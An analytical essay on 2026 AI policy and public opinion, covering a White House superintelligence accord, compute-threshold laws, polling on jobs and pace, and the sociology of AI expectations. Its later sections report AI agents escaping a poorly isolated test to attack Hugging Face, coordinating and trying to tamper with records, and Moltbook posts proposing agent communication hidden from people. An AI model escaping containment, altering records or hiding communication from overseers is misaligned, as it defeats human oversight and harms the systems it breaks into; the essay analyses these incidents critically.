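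The Trump administration was describing AI development as a race well before Altman declared the singularity. Its 2025 strategy, *Winning the Race*, presents winning as a national security and economic imperative, as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports. In late September 2026, as several AI executives urged caution, Trump said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

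The case for speed is strongest if a rival will keep going whatever the United States does. An American slowdown would then change only who builds superintelligence, and perhaps how openly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high" (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing to build superintelligence brings three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, partly because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides could believe they would win. And whoever finishes first might lose control of what they have built. They add in the abstract that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, an American push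 to get there first could prompt China to start racing too.

Even if the only goal is a lead the United States can use, the third danger can make racing the worse choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that at a careful pace the country has a 60 per cent chance of being first and, if it is, a 90 per cent chance of keeping control. Its chance of a usable lead is then 54 per cent. If racing raises the chance of being first to 80 per cent but cuts the chance of keeping control to 65 per cent, the chance of a usable lead falls to 52 per cent. Anyone who argues for speed needs a view on both chances, and Clayton's remark covers only one.

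Rendall and colleagues are more tentative about war. They accept that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither nuclear power is likely to attack the other over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. This complicates Chan and colleagues' proposal that countries agree norms for reporting early warning signs. Such a report could alarm a rival if it came alone, though it could reassure the rival if it came with an agreement to slow down.

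### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

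Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls on models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

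Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories left open the possibility of making the promises law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

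On 3 December, US officials and the companies that signed the accord agreed that each company would set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim for their board committees to have met by then. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary promises like these can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

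The phrase "during training" is the most useful part of the accord for anyone worried about runaway progress, because controls that start then could catch a misbehaving agent long before its release. But the four layers do not limit how much research a company automates or require it to tell the government when progress speeds up, so a company could pass every audit in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

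### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Clayton in charge. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Its stated purpose is to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans' interests. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role.

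The name comes from an executive order that Trump signed on the same day as the accord. The order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) quotes the order's stated reason, which is that official language should reflect the "transformative capabilities of these technologies". On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers people who keep using the old term "THE ENEMY", as Arnold & Porter report, but the order imposes nothing on private companies or citizens.

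For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so even a program that recommends films counts as superintelligent. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new definition, though only Congress can put it into law. A narrower definition could eventually single out systems that exceed human experts. If the present one stays, a law on "super intelligence" would cover nearly all AI, and officials would need another term for the kind that worries Hinton and Bengio.

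### One dialogue with two names

The relabelling of AI as "super intelligence" has already reached diplomacy. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The United States said both sides had agreed to that term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

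The two names may describe the same agenda, since "super intelligence" means AI in current American usage. So the title is no evidence that China has agreed to negotiate about machines more intelligent than people, or that either side has agreed to slow down. The incident channel has a more concrete use. If an agent escaped from an American company into Chinese computers, a quick explanation through the channel could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack.

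### A society of agents

Evans and colleagues object to policy built around a single runaway machine, because they think governments may end up preventing "a technology that may never exist". They also think the usual way of training AI to behave, in which people reward good answers, resembles a parent correcting a child and cannot scale to billions of agents. They want institutions instead, with roles and rules that stay the same no matter who fills the roles.

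In their examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring software for unequal treatment, and a court's AI checks whether risk assessments by an executive agency's AI are constitutional. Without such AIs, they write, a financial regulator would send business graduates with spreadsheets to find collusion between AI trading systems. They expect the technical protocols agents use to delegate work to matter as much as any law.

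Officials without AI will struggle to supervise companies that have it, a problem that this framing addresses and the other three mostly ignore. The framing also gives a clear reason to distrust the accord, since Evans and colleagues hold that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. An auditor chosen and paid by the company only partly meets that standard.

The weak point in using AI to audit AI is that a handful of companies make the most capable models. The labour department might audit a firm's hiring software with the same model the firm uses, and the audit would then miss the same bias as the software. Buying from a different supplier would help, but less so if an intelligence explosion happened inside one company, because that company's internal models would soon be better than anything a regulator could buy. Evans and colleagues do not specify what should trigger action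 in that case.

### A normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, base their policy proposals on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks that nobody predicted. They favour measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences for likely targets of attack. They oppose attempts to limit control of powerful AI to a trusted few, because they think this would concentrate power and make everyone else dependent on that group.

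Sector rules fit the same view. A medical regulator already knows how to recognize a dangerous device, and it can judge an AI system that reads scans without settling whether the singularity has begun. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, with special duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A change to the law in July postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

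The strongest objection to regulating AI by sector is that a company building its next model doesn't belong to one. It has no patients or borrowers at that stage, so regulators of hospitals and banks would have no reason to examine it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the results still have to pass through hospitals and banks before they change much. That answer works for products but not for an agent that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July, although the stronger cyber defences that Narayanan and Kapoor also favour would have helped in that case.

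### What triggers the binding laws

Legislators have mostly used the size of a model's training run to decide when AI rules apply, because a company can calculate it in advance. No major AI law uses a singularity or an intelligence explosion as its trigger.

| Law | What brings a company under it | AI used only inside the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations creates a presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate models for comparable capability or reach | Largely exempt if the model never reaches the market |
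| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations. The heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Covered. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's |

The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier training example falls just under the European threshold. Trained on the same text, it would need about 17 times as many parameters to reach the American threshold.

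Companies must also report critical safety incidents. In California they have 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and in New York they have 72 hours. California's SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

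Laws that apply only above a set amount of training compute are particularly ill-suited to the kind of explosion that Chan and colleagues fear. They are most concerned about better software, which lets companies get more ability from the same compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below California's threshold. After three years it would fall below Europe's as well. Faster progress would bring that date closer, so the law would stop covering these models soonest when it was most needed. Legislators can lower the thresholds, and the largest companies will probably keep training above them anyway, but smaller developers could match today's best models unnoticed.

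The rules for internal use are even patchier. Europe exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for other people. A lawyer could argue that an agent that designs a company's next product is essential to it, but the text also allows the opposite reading. The Act's accompanying code of practice does list the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider. California's law covers internal use directly, but a company could comply without revealing how much of its research is done by agents. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used for internal research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Adding a short list of indicators to California's quarterly summaries would fix much of this with little added burden.

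### What caused these policies

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the governors of California and New York signed theirs in 2025, so the declarations of July 2026 can't have caused these binding laws. Some of them do reflect older ideas about the singularity. The preamble to the European law mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and California's law includes a model that escapes its developer's control. These worries come from the tradition of Good and Vinge, but the laws describe them as events that an official could recognise in a report.

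Lobbying seems to have affected the strictness of AI laws more than talk of a singularity has. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which much of the technology industry opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that relies mainly on transparency. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations, but the final version caps them at $3 million.

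Much of what the White House did on AI in 2026 was a response to incidents. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, "seemingly in reaction to the cybersecurity risks", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The September accord followed a summer in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, and its first layer includes a promise that models will not hack. Even at the December meeting, officials repeated that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat.

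But the same incidents led Amodei to ask for a slower pace and Trump to ask for self-policing, so something else shaped the response. One possible influence is framing, since a president who sees AI development as a race will prefer controls that don't slow it down. Commercial interest would lead to much the same result, because the six companies gain from light rules and helped to shape these by signing them. The sequence of events is consistent with both explanations. The clearest effect of singularity talk on federal policy so far is the order on terminology, because that policy was about the wording itself.

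The Force's report in February should be a better test of whether concern about runaway progress has influenced an administration that rejects slowing down. If Clayton asks companies for the research indicators that Chan and colleagues list, that would suggest it has, although the same data would also help a government that only wanted to know whether it was winning.

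## How singularity talk shapes public expectations

Clayton's Force will report to Americans, who already expect AI to do a good deal of harm. Most think it will destroy jobs, and most want companies to develop it slowly. But few seem to expect an intelligence explosion, and there is little sign that talk of a singularity has changed their minds.

### When AI will overtake people

Pollsters ask the public how AI compares with people now and how it will compare later, but rarely ask them to name the year it will overtake people. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how capable AI is "compared to people who do these things professionally", and then how capable it will be in a decade. Each person rated 15 of 22 abilities, so about 750 people rated each one. The table gives the share who answered "much better" or "somewhat better".

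| Ability | AI is better now | AI will be better in a decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translating languages | 47 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Creating software | 34 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Conducting scientific research | 26 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Driving cars | 14 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Performing surgery | 14 per cent | 21 per cent |
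| Making complex ethical decisions | 10 per cent | 13 per cent |

Anyone who expected a singularity within ten years would presumably give much higher answers to the second question. People expect progress in driving and medicine, but hardly any in research, the ability that matters most to Good's argument.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found in October 2025 that Americans expected superhuman AI to arrive much later than AI at the level of human experts, though very few thought it would never arrive. Few thought that the first expert-level systems would quickly lead to superhuman ones, so most did not expect the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described.

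The public may be too cautious, at least about software. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members of the public gave 2037 as their median date for AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. Experts gave 2030 and superforecasters 2028. The public also expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to be three hours at the end of 2026. METR published a result slightly above that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. (The public panel consists largely of unusually engaged people from earlier studies, reweighted to match the US population.)

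Poll answers about whether AI is already more intelligent than people are hard to interpret. Between 16 and 20 July, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can think better or worse than the average person. A third said better, 29 per cent said worse and 25 per cent said about the same, which is close to a tie given the margin of error of about 4 points. The answers changed a great deal when YouGov named someone, partly because people were giving their opinion of the politicians named. Some 52 per cent said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51 per cent said it thinks better than Joe Biden, but only 23 per cent said it thinks better than the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

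### Jobs

Expectations about work are much gloomier. The four surveys in the table all polled American adults but asked different questions. The 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025), and the two most recent come from Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Expect fewer jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025, 1,128 people | Will AI eliminate more jobs than it creates? | 62 per cent |
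| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026, 1,099 people | Will AI increase or decrease the total number of US jobs? | 64 per cent |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 people | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | 71 per cent |
| Gallup | 2026 | Will AI reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years? | 79 per cent |

More people expect job losses within 10 years than within 20. This is more likely to reflect differences in the polls' wording than a belief that the jobs will come back. Pew and YouGov, for example, let people answer "not sure", and 14 to 18 per cent did. It is safer to compare answers to the same question over time. In Pew's surveys, the share who expect fewer jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. In Gallup's, it rose from 73 to 79 per cent in a year.

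People worry less about how AI will affect them than about how it will affect their industry or society. In YouGov's April survey, 41 per cent of workers expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry, and 36 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job, hours or pay. Of all adults, 61 per cent thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19 per cent expected it to affect their own life that much.

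These results don't carry over to other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares attitudes in more than 30 countries and finds the most optimism in Southeast Asia and lower expectations in Europe and North America.

### Whether to slow down

In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71 per cent of Americans said AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

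The strongest figures come from a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, in which 73 per cent wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Only 5 per cent wanted companies to go as quickly as possible. The institute has an interest in that result, and people can easily agree to "until proven safe" when nobody mentions the downsides of a pause or what China would do. But when YouGov asked a plainer question in April, 75 per cent also wanted more regulation, including 48 per cent who wanted much more.

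In the institute's poll, 73 per cent of respondents wanted advanced AI to be developed slowly, but about half expected companies to develop it quickly with minimal safeguards. At least a fifth of respondents therefore expected the opposite of what they wanted.

### Whether the declarations changed minds

None of these questions mentions the singularity. The surveys by Pew, YouGov and the Forecasting Research Institute also ended before Musk's unqualified declaration on 22 July and Altman's three days later, so they can't show how people reacted to them.

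Repeated surveys can show whether opinion was already shifting as talk of a singularity became common. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in summer 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The latest rise, from 50 to 52, is too small to distinguish from chance, which would take a difference of about 2.5 points between two surveys of this size.

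Young adults are an exception. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026. Over the same period, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Worry about starting a career is a simpler explanation than Musk's posts, though neither survey tested this.

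The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, while superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. Musk made his first singularity remark of 2026 between the two surveys, and any effect it had on the public was tiny.

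### How expectations act on the world

The beliefs of investors, engineers and governments may matter more than those of the public, because their decisions affect what gets built. Sociologists of expectations study how this happens. Harro van Lente, who helped found the field with *Promising Technology* (1993), described how promises turn into requirements. Engineers say something is possible, funders pay for it on that basis, and soon everyone in the engineers' field has to deliver it or explain why they can't.

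Moore's law, the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, is the standard example of a forecast shaping an industry's behavior. Chip makers, their suppliers and software companies all planned around it, and any company that didn't keep up would fall behind the others. The doublings required more and more research, and the shared schedule helped justify paying for it.

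Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They draw on Vinge's idea that anyone who expects superintelligence will want to reach it first.

A small change in belief can draw a company into the race to build AGI. Suppose, with invented figures, that being first is worth $1 trillion, that each competitor has a one-in-three chance of winning, and that taking part costs $50 billion. A company then breaks even if it gives AGI a 15 per cent chance of arriving in time, so it should stay out at 10 per cent and join at 20 per cent. Once it joins, it hires researchers and buys chips, which makes early AGI more likely and gives the next company more reason to join.

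Expectations can also gain authority as they pass from one group to another. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Altman and Musk both endorsed, bases its dates on surveys of experts rather than on Kurzweil's curves. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, and that many had probably already absorbed ideas about the singularity. Enthusiasts' beliefs could then reach executives and officials as expert forecasts.

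Fear also moves people to act. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave the warning as his reason for proposing steps towards global governance of AI, which makes this one of the better documented effects of such talk.

But belief can't make a technology possible. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated a law of accelerating progress from the doubling of coal output. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini also reason about competition without measuring how much of today's investment comes from belief in AGI and how much comes from customers who already pay for AI. Their argument is most convincing about timing, since money and talent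 can speed up the arrival of a technology that was possible anyway.

Language such as Altman's 2021 description of the coming future as "unstoppable" could also persuade people that there is no point in asking for anything else. The people who want slow development but expect fast development may already feel this way, or they may just have noticed what the companies are doing.

### Who was to blame for the Hugging Face attack

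Live Science reports that Musk counted incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents among the signs of the singularity, along with AI's solutions to unsolved mathematical problems. Describing such an attack as AI breaking free makes the agents the main actors and blames a technology that nobody can contain, so OpenAI seems almost like a bystander. It also flatters the company a little by implying that its product is extraordinarily powerful.

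Crowcroft blames people for the incident, calling it "incompetence on both sides", because OpenAI didn't isolate the test properly and, in his view, neither company has much expertise in network security. He says engineers isolate systems like this all the time. He and his colleagues designed a system that lets Britain's National Health Service work on confidential data behind two firewalls, and the country's financial regulator has tested trading algorithms in a closed environment for years.

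Marcus also attributes the attack to missing safeguards. Riemer and Peter, quoted in The Week, see "a gross failure of security governance on OpenAI's behalf". They name only OpenAI, while Crowcroft would also hold the victim partly responsible.

These readings lead to different remedies. If no company could have contained the agents, the remedy is to stop building such agents, and punishing OpenAI would achieve little. If OpenAI could have contained them with ordinary precautions, regulators, insurers and courts can ask the usual questions about who knew of the weakness, who should have fixed it and who pays for the damage.

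Crowcroft, Marcus, and Riemer and Peter have the better account of responsibility. The agents were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them, not seeking freedom. But this reading can make the agents sound less dangerous than they were. Most software does not try to escape a badly isolated test, but these agents coordinated with one another and tried to tamper with the records. Whoever runs a badly isolated test is at fault whatever is being tested, but it still matters how dangerous the software is.

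### Moltbook

Musk's January remark was about Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Some posts there discussed the agents' consciousness or proposed ways to communicate without people listening, and excited readers took them as signs of a takeoff.

Within days, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had no way of checking whether a poster was an agent, so a person could pass off a message as a machine's. The database listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Because of a separate security failure, Wiz could also read the database from outside.

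This doesn't show how many of the posts were written by people. But even a post that an agent did write is poor evidence of what the agent wants, because its owner can tell it what to write about and what character to play. Language models have also trained on a lot of science fiction, so they can easily produce a speech about machines waking up when the preceding text suggests one. Riemer and Peter call the resulting mistake "anthropomorphic seduction". Moltbook is a clearer example than Hugging Face, where investigators could examine what the agents had done as well as what they had written.

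### Who gains from the talk

Crowcroft told Live Science that Musk and people at OpenAI and Anthropic are talking nonsense "just to keep the hype afloat". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the idea of conscious machines serves to promote AI products. Companies do have a financial motive to encourage such talk, since shares in a company that might soon own a superintelligence are worth more than shares in one that sells office software.

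A motive for making a statement weakens it as evidence without making it false. Marcus notes that Musk has been making similar claims since at least 2017. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an executive would announce the singularity if it had begun, and a 60 per cent chance that he would announce it if it had not. A listener who previously thought there was a 20 per cent chance that it had begun should then raise that estimate only to 27 per cent.

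People accuse executives of self-interest when they warn of disaster as well as when they express hope. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says some of those who warn of disaster want regulation that would protect their companies from new competitors. If both hope and fear are profitable, the profit motive can't explain why an executive expresses one rather than the other. Huang dismisses talk of the singularity even though his company sells the chips that everyone in the AI race needs.

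Some of the people giving warnings also gave up well-paid jobs, although former employees may have a new organisation to promote or a grievance against their old employer. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI before he wrote *AI 2027*. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, also signed Chan and colleagues' paper.

These warnings are good evidence that the fear of runaway AI is sincere and not just a sales technique. They don't support the claim that the singularity has begun, since Hinton and Bengio say only that an intelligence explosion is possible. They are also less independent than one might assume from their number, because many of the people involved have read the same books and know one another. Hinton, who has described himself as "mildly depressed", has said that optimists and pessimists differ mostly in mood.

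### Tool, colleague, authority or threat

Most Americans seem to see AI as a fallible tool, although much talk of the singularity presents it as a superior mind that people will either obey or fear. In YouGov's April survey, 47 per cent trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information and 45 per cent trusted it little or not at all.

They are much less willing to treat AI as an authority. Only 23 per cent trusted it to make ethical decisions, and 13 per cent thought that in a decade it would judge court cases better than professionals do. Experts are more hopeful about AI as an adviser. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 58 per cent of experts expected it to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of the public. Two-thirds of each group expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

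Some OpenAI researchers would give up part of their team to keep their AI agents, which are already something like colleagues to them. An office worker might see the same agents as replacements. So far, people fear that AI will compete for jobs far more than they fear that it will endanger human survival. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 16 per cent picked AI, compared with 22 per cent for a meteor or asteroid and 55 per cent for nuclear war.

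Gallup found that only 27 per cent of Americans have some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, 41 per cent have no trust in them, up from 29 per cent. Companies would benefit if stories about machines breaking free shifted some of this distrust onto the machines.

Stories about AI escaping may change whom people hold responsible for the damage, but this is still conjecture. A pollster could test it by describing the Hugging Face attack to half of a random sample as an escape and to the other half as a failure to secure a test, then asking everyone who should pay for the damage.
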